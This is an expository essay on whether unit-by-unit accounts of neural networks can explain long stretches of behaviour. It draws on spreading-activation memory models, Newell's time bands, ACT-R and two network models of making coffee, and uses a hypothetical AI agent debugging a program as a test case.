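# Can unit-by-unit accounts of neural networks explain an hour of behaviour?

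## What is a unit-by-unit explanation of a network?

A neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units or nodes, and connections of varying strength between them. Some networks are models of the brain or of human memory, while others, such as the language models behind today's chatbots, are engineered tools. Either kind can be described completely, at least in principle, by listing its units, the strength of every connection, and the number each unit holds at each moment. A unit-by-unit explanation, or unit-level account, derives what the network does from that list. This works well for very small networks and very brief events, but it is much less clear how much it can explain when the behaviour lasts an hour.

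### Units, weights and activations

The number that a unit holds at a given moment is its activation, and the strength of a connection is its weight. To find how strongly one unit affects another, multiply the sender's activation by the weight of the connection. In the example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 produce an influence of 0.02. A unit with many incoming connections adds up all these influences. Some of them may be negative, because a negative weight means that activity in the sender holds the receiver down. The unit then puts the total through an activation function, which fixes its new activation:

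activation of *u* = *f* (sum over all senders *i* of activation of *i* × weight from *i* to *u*)

The function *f* can be a sharp threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, a total of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a total of 0.2 gives 0. *f* can also be a smooth S-shaped curve, which turns a total of 0.7 into about 0.9.

Most networks have their units in layers. Input units receive the data, hidden units process it, and output units hold the result. In a feed-forward network, activity runs only from input towards output, and the same input always produces the same output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that a model of short-term memory needs recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers.

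All the units do much the same sum, so a network that pronounces English differs from one that sorts animals almost entirely in its weights. People rarely set the weights by hand, because even two layers of 100 units each, with every input joined to every output, have 10,000 connections. Instead, a training procedure shows the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, often over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, list four main components of such a system: the units, the equations that determine their activations, the weighted connections, and the learning rules that change the weights. A unit-level account of behaviour takes the finished weights as given, so it needs everything on that list except the learning rules.

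### Named nodes and spread-out patterns

Psychologists built spreading-activation networks as models of memory. Each node stands for a named concept or fact, and activity placed on one node flows along the links to its neighbours and fades.

Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, used a network of this kind to predict how long people take to recognise a sentence. His subjects memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". They then saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one. In the model, reading the sentence activates the nodes for lawyer and park, activity spreads from both at once, and recognition occurs when the two streams meet and their total reaches a threshold. Each concept divides a limited amount of activity among its links. The model therefore predicts that a sentence takes longer to recognise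 when its location appears in three studied sentences than when it appears in only one. As predicted, the average time to accept a studied sentence rose from 1.169 seconds when its location appeared in one sentence to 1.248 seconds when it appeared in three.

According to the same model, experts should be the slowest to recall a fact in their own field, because they have the most links there, but they usually aren't. People took 2.16 seconds to verify a fact about Ted Kennedy and 2.50 seconds for a comparable one about Birch Bayh, a less familiar senator. Anderson's later experiments partly resolved this by showing that the slowing from extra links shrinks with heavy practice, and also when people can judge whether a statement fits what they know instead of whether they have seen it before. I think the model's chief merit is that one can see exactly where it goes wrong.

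A connectionist network usually has no node for lawyer or park. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe the arrangement with an example about apes. A pattern of activity over many units represents the chimpanzee, and each of those units also takes part in the patterns for other things. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on the connections that leave the active units. The gorilla's pattern shares many of those units, so the network now also leans towards the conclusion that gorillas like onions, though nobody wrote a rule to that effect. In a network with one node per animal, the change would stay with the chimpanzee unless the modeller added some further process to spread it. The price of the distributed scheme is that every weight helps to store many patterns, and nobody can point to the place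 where the fact about the onions is. (Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, is an extreme case.)

Units don't have to stand for objects. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, mentions models in which units stand for goals and actions, such as the goal of typing a particular letter or the movement of the left index finger. It also mentions models in which a unit stands only for some aspect of a goal or a hypothesis.

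The two kinds of network are hard to distinguish cleanly, as Hinton and colleagues concede, because activity that starts at a named node also spreads to many others. The named node does give the theorist a single place to attach a word. In *Spreading Activation over Distributed Microfeatures*, Hendler derived one kind of network from the other. He trained a small network with three hidden units and eight output nodes, activated one output node, and let the activity spread back through the learned weights to the hidden units and out to the other seven output nodes. Activity from node 1 reached node 2 with a strength of 0.80. Once every pair has such a figure, a table of direct links between output nodes can replace the hidden units. In a second network, whose output nodes had names, the derived links led from "John threw the fight" to one sense of "threw" and from "John threw the ball" to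 another. Hendler called the example contrived and left open whether the method would work on realistic problems.

### Three nodes, worked by hand

Suppose a network has three nodes, with dog linked to cat and cat linked to milk. Each link has a weight of 0.2 and carries activation in both directions. At every step, each node keeps half of its activation and adds 0.2 times the activation of each neighbour. Unlike Anderson's concepts, these nodes do not divide a fixed supply among their links. Dog starts at 1 and the others at 0.

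After one step, dog has kept 0.5, cat has received 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and milk is still at 0 because its only neighbour, cat, was at 0 when the step began. In the second step, dog keeps 0.25 and receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from cat, for a total of 0.29. Cat keeps 0.1 and receives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from dog, for a total of 0.20. Milk receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from cat. The next two steps work the same way.

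| Step | Dog | Cat | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.063 |

At step 4, cat becomes more active than dog, although all the activity started at dog. The list of nodes and links shows why. Cat has two neighbours that pass activity to it, and dog has only one. We can test this explanation by cutting the link between cat and milk. Dog and cat then have one neighbour each, and cat stays below dog however long the process runs (0.116 against 0.124 at step 4).

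The account also covers other starting points. If cat starts at 1 and the rest at 0, one step gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. For this network, the unit-level account is a short, complete explanation that leaves nothing for a higher-level description to explain.

### A language model in the same terms

A language model is a connectionist network with billions of weights. It works on text that a separate program has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run from input to the prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. Each token starts the pass as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The additions come from attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and they recalculate for each text how much to take from each token. Feed-forward layers, also called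 MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, are made of the units and weights described above and process one token's position at a time. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in for the next pass. Within a pass, information moves only forward through the layers. One pass affects the next only through the text, since the model could recompute all its earlier activity from the text alone.

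So the unit-level account of a language model differs from the one for dog, cat and milk only in size. It's fair to ask why size should matter.

### What an explanation has to do

People generally want an explanation of behaviour to predict new cases and the effects of interventions, such as cutting a link or removing a cue. They also want it to be short enough to use.

A simulation shows why an explanation must also be brief. If all the weights of a language model are copied onto a second computer, the copy can predict what the original will do with any new text, given the same random choices of token, and anyone can switch off a unit in the copy to see what follows. No explanation could do better on prediction and intervention. But because the copy is exactly as large as the model it was meant to explain, its owner may still not understand why the model gave a particular answer.

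An explanation of a network has to be short enough for someone to understand, because people need to check it for mistakes and use it to decide whether to change the network. An explanation that no one can take in is useless for either purpose, even if every line is correct. How short it must be depends on the reader, not the network, and a more patient reader could use a longer one, so brevity is a matter of degree.

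Unit-by-unit explanations become unwieldy even in networks far smaller than a language model. Bechtel and Abrahamsen ran a network that James McClelland designed in 1981 to store facts about two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has 68 units: one for each of the 27 gang members, one for each of their names, and 14 for properties such as age and occupation. They activated the units for a Jet in his thirties who is divorced and has a junior-high education. A man called George fits this description except that he is in his twenties. After 70 rounds of updating, the units for George and for Jim, whose properties are identical, stood at 0.31, and the unit for a man called Al stood at 0.30. The full unit-level account of this result contains 68 × 70 = 4,760 activations, more than anyone would read. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain it in one line by saying that the network finds the best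 match, and that each of these men fits three of the four cues.

That line is a good higher-level description, but a short explanation still has to get its predictions right, and this one leaves something out. According to the table of gang members, two more Jets, Mike and Ralph, also fit three of the four cues, yet Bechtel and Abrahamsen do not name them among the leaders. This is probably because George, Jim and Al are all burglars, while Mike and Ralph are not. Burglary was not among the cues, but as the units for the burglars become active, they activate the burglar unit, which passes activity back to them. To see this, one has to follow the connections as well as count matches. Hinton and colleagues likewise warned in 1986 that a modeller who has put in all the connections by hand will easily believe that he understands the network, but that this understanding "can often be illusory"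 when the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Breakfast and a broken program

Two pieces of behaviour will serve as test cases. In one, a person makes breakfast. She puts bread in the toaster, fills the kettle, answers the phone, butters the toast, makes coffee and adds milk. This takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, and she has done it hundreds of times. An explanation should show why the steps come in this order, how she resumes the task after the phone call, and why she pours the milk twice on some mornings.

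In the other, an AI agent spends an hour repairing a program. Such an agent is a language model inside software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test. The software adds each result to the text, and the model continues from there. The sequence of observations, outputs and actions is called the agent's trajectory. Suppose this agent reads the error report, edits the wrong file, runs the tests, which fail, drops its first idea after twenty minutes and finds the real fault half an hour later. We would like to know why it began with the wrong file, what made it change course, and whether it would still have changed course if one of the tests had passed by accident.

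An investigator can measure far more of the agent than of the person. No one can record the activity of every neuron in the person's brain or measure the strength of every connection, so a unit-level account of her breakfast has to come from a model that someone builds and compares with her behaviour. The agent's developer has every weight and can log every activation for the full hour. If a complete list of units and their activity were enough to explain long stretches of behaviour, it should be able to explain the agent's.

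## What separates a unit's activity from an hour of behaviour?

A neuron fires in about a millisecond, and an hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds. A unit-by-unit account of an hour of behaviour, such as making and eating breakfast, has to connect these two timescales, so it helps to know what happens at the timescales between them.

### Newell's bands

In 1990 the psychologist Allen Newell arranged human actions by how long they take. Each row of his scale lasts roughly ten times as long as the row below it, and every three rows make up a band. Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, reproduces the scale, which looks like this when each band takes up one line:

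| Band | Durations | What takes this long |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1, 1 and 10 milliseconds | Organelle (a part of a cell), neuron, neural circuit |
| Cognitive | 100 milliseconds, 1 second, 10 seconds | Deliberate act, operation, unit task |
| Rational | Minutes, 10 minutes, hours | Task |
| Social | Days, weeks, months | (no entry) |

An hour of behaviour belongs in the rational band, as does a fifteen-minute breakfast. A glance at the kettle is a deliberate act. Buttering a slice of toast is a unit task, a piece of work that people treat as separate, ignoring the larger job until they finish it. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) adds a historical band at the top for years, decades and centuries.

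Newell thought that the fixed machinery of the mind matters a lot in the cognitive band, little in the rational band and not at all in the social band. If someone has half a second to multiply seven by eight, whether she succeeds depends on how fast her memory works. If she has a minute, she can recall the answer, add up eight sevens or check one method against the other, and she will say 56 in any case. An observer can then learn from her answer what she knows and what she was trying to do, but very little about the processing behind it.

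The durations come from human bodies, so they do not apply to an AI agent, but an agent's hour of behaviour also has levels. One forward pass produces a token, a string of tokens makes a command, and a series of commands makes an attempt at a repair.

### Anderson's three theses

Psychologists often measure effects of ten milliseconds, while a school course takes about 100 hours. Anderson asked whether anything connects the two, and divided the question into three claims. His Decomposition Thesis is that learning over 100 hours consists of many brief events in which people learn small units of knowledge. Some psychologists instead believe that learning depends on sudden reorganisations of what a person knows. The Relevance Thesis is that teachers can get better results by attending to the fine detail. The Modeling Thesis is that simulations of a person's mental steps can connect the detail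 to the outcome. He examined the evidence at three durations because a claim might hold for events of ten seconds but fail for shorter ones.

At the ten-second scale, he found good evidence for all three theses. His group had built tutoring programs for mathematics and computer programming, each based on about 500 rules for a typical course. One geometry rule is that a student who wants to prove two triangles congruent should try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The program matches a student's steps to the rules and estimates which ones he has mastered. Those estimates predicted how well students did on whole problems, which supports decomposition. Students learned more slowly when the same feedback came later and in larger portions, and they learned better when the program picked problems to suit the rules they found hard. The program made these choices using a running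 model of the student, so the tutors also support the Modeling Thesis.

For actions of a few hundred milliseconds, the best evidence comes from eye movements. Students using an algebra tutor left about 40% of its messages unread. Anderson and Scott Douglass built a version that tracked their gaze. If a student made an error, did not correct it and spent ten seconds without properly looking at the error message, a voice said "Read the help message." Students with this version reached the same level of mastery 20% faster. Anderson admits that they may have gained only by reading more messages. But they also looked at the algebraic formula for as long on the fourth day as on the first, while the comparison group looked at it less and less, so the prompts changed the fine detail of how they worked. He counts this as support for relevance but leaves the Modeling Thesis open here, because the prompts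 were triggered by simple timers and not by a simulation of the student's gaze.

At ten milliseconds, only the Decomposition Thesis has his full support. It rests largely on ACT-R, his theory of the mind's fixed machinery, in which every stored fact *i* has an activation:

A*ᵢ* = B*ᵢ* + sum over all elements *j* of the current goal of (W*ⱼ* × S*ⱼᵢ*)

B*ᵢ* is a base level that rises with recent and frequent use. W*ⱼ* is the attention that element *j* receives, and S*ⱼᵢ* is the strength of its association with the fact. The time to retrieve the fact is F × e^(−A*ᵢ*), where F is a constant. After *n* units of practice the base level is about 0.5 × ln(*n*), so retrieval time is proportional to 1/√*n*, and four times the practice halves it. Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise recognising the same sentences for ten days. The equations, with a constant added for reading the words and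 pressing the key, matched the average times closely (correlation 0.986).

It is harder to show that such small differences matter to a student. Haverty gave some students practice in the 17-times table and others practice in the 19-times table, then asked them to find the pattern in sequences such as 38, 57, 76. They solved 37% of the problems that matched their table and 21% of those that did not. So fluent recall helps with a larger task, but Haverty used ordinary practice, not practice chosen using timings at the ten-millisecond level. Nobody had yet shown that choosing practice that way improved anything, so Anderson left the questions of relevance and modelling open.

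This helps a unit-level account less than it may seem to. The base level of a fact summarises neural processes that ACT-R does not describe. Anderson was also asking how people improve over 100 hours, and a theory could be right about that without explaining why someone fills the kettle before she butters the toast. He concluded that even his own purpose would require joining several kinds of model, such as one to follow the unit tasks and another to break each of them down.

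### How quickly activation fades

The network of dog, cat and milk shows why passing activity alone cannot cover an hour of behaviour. At each step, dog keeps 50% of its activation and passes 20% to cat, so only 70% remains. Cat passes 20% to each of its two neighbours, so 90% of its activation remains. The total for the whole network starts at 1 and is 0.32 after four steps. After the first few steps, it shrinks by about 22% per step, and it first falls below 0.01 at step 19.

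If each step stands for 50 milliseconds, an hour has 72,000 steps, and the total at the end of the hour is less than 10⁻⁷⁶⁰⁰.

Stronger links would slow the decay, but their strengths would have to be set very precisely. For 1% of the activation to remain after an hour, the network would have to retain at least 99.994% of its total activation at every step. If it retained 100.01%, the total would grow more than a thousandfold over the hour.

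Networks whose units have thresholds and ceilings can escape this problem, because a group of units that excite one another can hold a pattern at a steady level. *Spreading Activation in an Attractor Network With Latching Dynamics* (Lerner, Bentin and Shriki, 2012) contrasts these attractor networks with spreading-activation models, in which activity fades with time and distance once the outside input stops. In an attractor network, the units settle into a stored pattern and stay there. This explains how a pattern can last, but not how someone making breakfast moves from the kettle to the toaster. Lerner and colleagues made the connections weaken with use, so that their network leaves one pattern after a while and moves to another without outside input. They wanted to explain how reading one word speeds up recognition of a related one. In making breakfast, the next step also has to depend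 on what has already happened, such as whether the water has boiled.

### What lasts longer

Something must connect the start of the hour to its end, and of the several candidates, weights last longest. Hundreds of earlier breakfasts have changed the connections in the woman's brain, which is why she tends to do things in the same order. But these connection weights barely change during a single breakfast, so they cannot record how far she has got.

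For that she may rely on a memory of this particular morning, such as filling the kettle before the phone rang. In a brain, such a memory probably also involves changed connections, but a single event is enough to form it.

Her goal lasts too. *Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance* (Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, 2003) describes intentions as slowly changing constraints on fast movements. In its example, someone in the shower loses hold of the soap and juggles it back under control. He could not have planned those movements, but his aim of keeping hold of the soap limits which ones he makes. Calling something a goal doesn't explain how the brain maintains it. The units involved may hold a steady pattern, or the sight of the kitchen may keep renewing the goal.

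She also relies on the kitchen to keep track of what she has done. She can see whether the kettle is full and the bread is buttered, so she doesn't need to remember doing either. An account restricted to the units in her brain would leave out this part of what controls her next move.

The repairing agent's case is simpler. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the text is the only link between one forward pass and the next, and it has to carry the agent's goal, its memory of what it has tried and its test results. The files it has edited affect the model only when their contents enter the text. If the agent drops its first idea after twenty minutes, something added to the text since it started must explain why it did so then and not earlier, apart from any chance in the choice of tokens. An investigator can delete the lines that report the failed tests, let the model continue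 from there, and see whether it still changes course. The most useful thing to know about the previous twenty minutes may therefore be a higher-level description, such as "three tests failed".

### A thousand steps in a row

Small errors accumulate even in an account that includes all these carriers. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets 1,000 steps in a row right is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The chance falls to one half after only 69 steps. To have an even chance of getting all 1,000 right, the account would need to be correct 99.93% of the time at each step, and for the 72,000 steps in an hour, about 99.999%.

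The assumption that mistakes are independent matters. If they all fell in one run out of every hundred, an account with the same average accuracy would get the other ninety-nine runs entirely right. But a step-by-step account that is slightly wrong in many places will usually fail to predict the exact course of a long run.

Anderson met a version of this problem in his tutoring programs. If a student has three plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are nearly 3.5 billion ways through the problem, and no program could prepare for them all. Instead, the programs track what the student does and discard every path that doesn't fit. They fail to recognise only about 1% of students' actions. After a failure, the program starts again from the student's real position, so the error doesn't carry over to later steps. An investigator with a full log of an agent's hour can work in the same way. This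 would produce a commentary on the run that is correct at nearly every step, but it would not be a forecast made at the start.

In most cases nobody needs the exact path. The woman can pick up the knife with either hand and butter either slice first, and the toast still ends up buttered. An account that gets the hand wrong is mistaken about one step but not about the outcome. Anderson makes a similar point about eye movements. When a student solves 5*x*/9 = 35/3, a glance that lands near the fraction bar may mean that he is reading the 5, reading the 9, or just getting his bearings. A tutor doesn't have to know which for each glance, as long as it can work out which algebraic step he intends. Anderson adds that the tutor may need the glances to work out that intention, so the fine detail still has some value as evidence.

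People and agents also correct their errors, which prevents small deviations from adding up. Suppose a person goes wrong at 1% of her steps. If she never repairs anything, her chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a lasting error is 0.00004. If she notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 0.37, and if she repairs 99 in 100, to 0.90. To predict the outcome, one mainly has to know which errors she will notice and what she will do about them.

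Long behaviour is regular mostly in its goals and results, because variation between one run and the next tends to cancel out there. Van Orden and colleagues note that every swing of a hammer follows its own path. The swings are alike in driving in the nail. The exact path of the hammer over an hour would therefore be a poor place to look for laws.

Goals and knowledge are not the only influences on behaviour in the rational band. A tired cook, for example, may leave the milk out despite knowing exactly what to do. Personality Project's *The Psychological Spectrum* describes how the main influences on performance change as the period of observation grows. Over milliseconds, the situation has a very strong effect. Over seconds, arousal and the choice between speed and accuracy matter more, and over tens of minutes, so do differences between people and the demands of sustained effort.

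Some steps have effects that never cancel out. If one of the agent's tests passes by accident, the agent loses the signal that would have led it to correct its mistake, and the rest of the hour may go differently. An explanation has to find these steps and treat them in detail, but it can skip most of the others.

### Does performance come apart into components?

Anderson's approach assumes that one can divide performance into parts, study them separately and put them together again. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) presents ACT-R as several modules and an explanation of how they work together. Van Orden and colleagues reject Anderson's assumption. In their view, the processes of mind and body continually change one another, across fast and slow time scales, so no one can assign each process a share of the behaviour. They compare this to oil heating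 in a pan, where colliding molecules give rise to rolling currents that then govern how the molecules move.

Their evidence comes from the irregular variation that most experimenters average away. Ten students said "ta" into a microphone as quickly as possible whenever a signal appeared, 1,100 times in about half an hour. Another 20 students read 1,100 words aloud in about 45 minutes. The researchers kept each person's response times in order and split them into waves of different lengths. If successive responses were unrelated, long and short waves would have equal power (the square of their height). In ideal pink (1/f) noise, a wave twice as long has twice the power, so slow drifts dominate and responses many trials apart still resemble each other. On average, doubling the length raised the power by about 58% in the "ta" task and 22% in the reading task. The pattern vanished when the researchers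 shuffled the order of the trials.

Van Orden and colleagues argue that this should not happen if a fixed set of components starts at the signal and stops at the response. Some of the processes involved must last longer than a single trial. Van Orden and colleagues interpret the noise as a sign that these processes organise themselves without a controller.

In *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand*, Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff (2005) reply that the tests had ruled out only a complete lack of correlation. A process with a short memory, in which each response depends on the last one or two, would also have passed them. They fitted 18 models to the same data, half with short memory only and half with an added long-range term. Depending on the task and the statistical criterion, the short-memory models received between about a third and somewhat over half of the total support. Most of these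 comparisons therefore favoured long-range correlation, though not by much.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also deny that pink noise would prove the larger claim. The sum of many independent components, each with a short memory of a different length, can produce it. Self-organising systems also don't always show it. In a standard model of a sand pile, the total mass fluctuates as pink noise if grains fall along the walls, but not if they fall at random places in the interior. Wagenmakers and colleagues asked for a specific model of how self-organisation produces human responses, which Van Orden's group had not offered.

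Van Orden, Holden and Turvey (2005) replied in *Human Cognition and 1/f Scaling* that the apparent short memory came from a step in the data preparation that removes slow trends, which they had used themselves. When they left that step out, they saw no sign of short memory. They also had one of the original participants respond 8,192 times over about three hours, and the pink noise continued throughout. They conceded that pink noise is not sufficient evidence for self-organisation. The statistical argument continued. Thornton and Gilden offered a method for telling short-memory series from pink noise, and Farrell, Wagenmakers and Ratcliff (2006), in *1/f noise in human cognition*, questioned whether pink noise is ubiquitous.

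The experiments make it hard to treat an hour of responses as unrelated events, since even short-memory models link each response to earlier ones. They give much weaker grounds for abandoning explanations based on components. Saying "ta" 1,100 times also involves no changing goal or sequence of steps to track, so it is a poor model of making breakfast.

If Van Orden and colleagues are right, a complete list of units and connections can't be shortened by describing one component at a time. The complete list could still account for the behaviour, because it includes every interaction. They propose modelling behaviour at the level where it appears, because systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale patterns. On that point they are closer to Newell than the rest of the dispute would suggest.

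## Can a network model explain a routine task such as making coffee?

Two network models of making instant coffee support opposite views on whether routine behaviour can be divided into components. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice (2000) gave each part of the task, such as adding sugar, its own node. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) trained a network to make coffee without such nodes.

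Both models address a problem that the psychologist Karl Lashley raised in 1951. Someone who has just stirred her coffee may need to reach for the sugar, reach for the milk or start drinking, so the stirring alone can't determine what she does next. The coffee also looks the same with or without sugar, so she needs some record of what she is doing and how far she has got. Lashley concluded that people represent the sequence as a whole, and he called this representation a schema.

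### A node for every subtask

In Cooper and Shallice's model, a schema is a node that stands for a piece of goal-directed action. The top schema is Prepare Instant Coffee. Schemas such as Add Sugar from Bowl and Add Milk from Carton are below it, and single actions such as Pick Up and Pour are at the bottom. Goals link each level to the next, because there may be several ways to reach the same goal, such as taking sugar from a bowl or a packet. The program has 22 schemas, including distractions such as Drink from Container, and it works with two hands and 13 objects on a simulated breakfast tray. Cooper and Shallice built the hierarchy by hand, and the model does not learn.

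Each schema has an activation between 0 and 1, with a resting level of 0.1. On every cycle, the program combines four influences on it. One comes from the schema above, once the model has selected that schema:

top-down influence = activation of the schema above ÷ number of that schema's subgoals

Another comes from competing schemas:

lateral influence = −(sum over all competitors *c* of (activation of *c* − 0.1))

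The other two are the schema's own activation, which normally feeds back to raise itself further, and the objects on the tray, which activate schemas that could use them. The program takes a weighted sum of all four and adds a little random noise. The weight of input from earlier cycles shrinks by a fifth with each cycle, so activations rise and fall smoothly. The model selects a schema when its activation passes 0.6. A high-level schema then starts to activate the ones below it, and a bottom-level schema carries out its action.

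### Picking up the spoon

In the run that Cooper and Shallice print, the model selects Add Sugar from Bowl on cycle 198. This schema has four subgoals: hold an implement, fill it with sugar, empty it into the mug, and put it down. If its activation is 0.8, it sends 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 each to Pick Up, Dip Spoon and Empty Spoon. A rule keeps it from sending any to Put Down until the sugar is in the mug.

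Pick Up, Dip Spoon and Empty Spoon are now equally active. A free hand and small objects within reach further activate Pick Up, but not the other two, because a spoon can't be dipped or emptied while it is still on the tray. As Pick Up's activation rises, it inhibits the others. When it reaches 0.5, for example, its lateral influence on each of them is −0.4 before weighting. Pick Up passes 0.6 on cycle 222.

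The model still has to select an object to pick up. Every object has separate activations as a source, a target and an implement. Add Sugar from Bowl requires an implement, and the spoon is the most active one, so the left hand picks up the spoon. Pick Up then has no subgoals left to achieve, so its influence on itself turns negative and its activation falls. On cycle 226 the model deselects it and marks "hold an implement" as achieved. Now that the hand is holding a spoon, Dip Spoon gets support from the tray, and the model selects it on cycle 242.

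The model makes a cup of coffee in 12 actions over 397 cycles. Its 22 schemas go through 22 × 397 = 8,734 activations in that time, but a reader can work out why each step happened from the printed transcript, which has only 43 lines. This is easy because the nodes already have names like Add Sugar, so any explanation that mentions them is a higher-level description from the start. The model shows that a network of subtasks can produce an orderly sequence, but it does not explain that sequence in terms of units that mean little on their own.

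The model also relies on ordinary program code, outside the flow of activation, to keep the list of subgoals, mark those that are complete, and block schemas whose turn has not come. Botvinick and Plaut object that the model therefore assumes an important part of what it is supposed to explain.

### A network without schema nodes

Botvinick and Plaut's network has 108 units (39 input, 50 hidden and 19 output) and about 5,400 connections. The input units describe the object the simulated person is looking at and the object in her hand, and two of them can encode an instruction to make coffee or tea. The hidden units have recurrent connections, so each one receives the activations of all 50 from the previous step. Each output unit stands for one action, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". After each action, a small program updates the scene and supplies the next input.

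In Botvinick and Plaut's version of the task, making and drinking a coffee takes 37 steps: 12 shifts of gaze, 24 actions with the hands or mouth, and a final signal that the task is done. The sugar can go in before or after the cream and can come from a packet or a bowl, which gives four sequences. Tea takes 20 steps and includes the same sugar routine. They also trained the network on 267 single-step examples, which showed what a person might plausibly do with each possible arrangement of the objects.

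Training went through the whole set 20,000 times. Each pass included eight coffee sequences, so the network trained on 160,000 of them, although about 80,000 were enough for it to choose every action correctly. A person making three cups a day would need about 73 years to get that much practice. Botvinick and Plaut prefer to interpret the repetitions as the brain replaying memories, and they point out that a network learns a new task faster if it already knows how the objects work. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action*, which later proposed training such networks by reward, still lists the implausible learning regime as one of the model's two major shortcomings.

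The trained network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

### How the network keeps its place

After adding cream, the network has to look for the sugar if it hasn't added any yet, or put down the spoon and drink if it has. The scene is identical in both cases, so only the hidden units can record whether the sugar has been added.

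The activations of the 50 units at any step define a point in a 50-dimensional space, and this point moves as the task proceeds. Botvinick and Plaut call its path a trajectory, though unlike an agent's trajectory, it is a series of internal states. They plotted these paths using multidimensional scaling, which draws points on a flat page while preserving the distances between them as accurately as possible.

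Botvinick and Plaut compared the network's path for adding sugar from a packet when making coffee with its path for the same routine when making tea. The actions and inputs are the same, and the two paths have much the same shape, but one is slightly displaced from the other. This displacement, which they call "shading", preserves the information about which drink the network is making. The path for adding cream is likewise displaced according to whether the cup already has sugar in it.

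Shading helps with tasks that are only roughly hierarchical. The researchers give the example of a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A modeller who builds a hierarchy has to choose between a single sugar schema, which can't vary with the customer, and several separate ones, which don't capture how much the routines have in common. The researchers grant that a more elaborate hierarchy could get round this. After retraining, their network made all three versions without error, and its paths were similar wherever the steps were similar.

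### Slips and brain damage

Healthy people often make mistakes in routine tasks. In a diary study by the psychologist James Reason, 35 volunteers recorded an average of just under one slip each per day. Slips tend to happen when people are distracted and at the transition between parts of a task. They usually consist of a familiar routine performed correctly but out of place, such as putting on gardening boots on the way to the car.

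Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding random noise to the hidden activations after each step. With a little noise, the network also made errors mainly at the transitions between subtasks, and most of these errors involved intact routines. It left out the sugar, added it twice, or put cream in the tea. It was more likely to put cream in the tea when coffee had been more common in its training relative to tea. The odds were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common as tea.

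They examined one slip closely, in which the network adds coffee, sugar and cream and then starts adding sugar again. For each step of adding cream, they took two reference hidden states from runs without noise, one with sugar already in the cup and one without. In ten noisy runs that ended in this slip, the hidden state was on average closer to the no-sugar reference by the time the cream was in. It had usually become closer several steps earlier, while the network was still handling the carton. This did not change the network's behaviour at that point, because the next action was the same with or without sugar in the cup.

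The two reference patterns are also more alike in the middle of the subtask than at either end, so noise confuses them most easily there. The model therefore predicts that a distraction halfway through adding cream should cause more errors at the next transition than a distraction just before that transition, even though the second is closer to the choice. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by having people make coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions, and the results matched the prediction. This is probably the best evidence for the model, since the prediction comes from the details of its internal states. For the woman making breakfast, it suggests that a phone call halfway through adding the milk is more likely to lead to a mistake than one as she finishes.

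With more noise, the network behaved like patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who have trouble with everyday tasks involving several objects after brain damage. Errors began to appear within subtasks as well as between them. The proportion of actions that contributed to no completed subtask rose smoothly from 1% at a noise variance of 0.10 to 58% at 0.50. Omissions also made up a growing share of errors as the total increased, as they do across patients, but the shares themselves fit less well. At a variance of 0.20, omissions were 77% of the network's errors, compared with roughly 30% to 40% in studies of patients.

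Cooper and Shallice simulated the same syndrome by weakening the influence of higher schemas relative to that of the objects on the tray. With a moderate reduction, the model's proportion of aimless actions was similar to that of a patient known as HH. But HH put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times over 28 breakfasts, and the model hardly ever used the wrong object in this simulation. It also never repeated a subtask after doing something else, because it had already marked that subtask as complete. So it can't explain why someone adds milk, then sugar, and then milk again, whereas Botvinick and Plaut's network can.

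The hierarchical model does better on timing. People with Parkinson's disease are often slow to start a sequence of actions but carry it out at a fairly normal speed. When Cooper and Shallice reduced the feedback from each schema's own activation, the time before the first action rose from about 113 cycles to 1,439, while the rest of the task took only slightly longer (445 cycles instead of 390). The effect disappeared when they added a rule that the coffee must go in first, which suggests that such patients should start more easily when they have fewer options. Botvinick and Plaut's network takes one cycle for every action, so it can't show this delay.

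### Units or whole states?

Botvinick and Plaut's explanation of the second helping of sugar does not mention a single hidden unit. It relies on how far the whole hidden state lies from each of the two reference patterns. The ordinary distance between a state *a* and a pattern *r* is

distance = √(sum over the 50 hidden units *i* of (*aᵢ* − *rᵢ*)²)

This replaces 50 numbers with one. If the no-sugar pattern is the closer of the two at the end of the cream subtask, the network will probably go back to the sugar.

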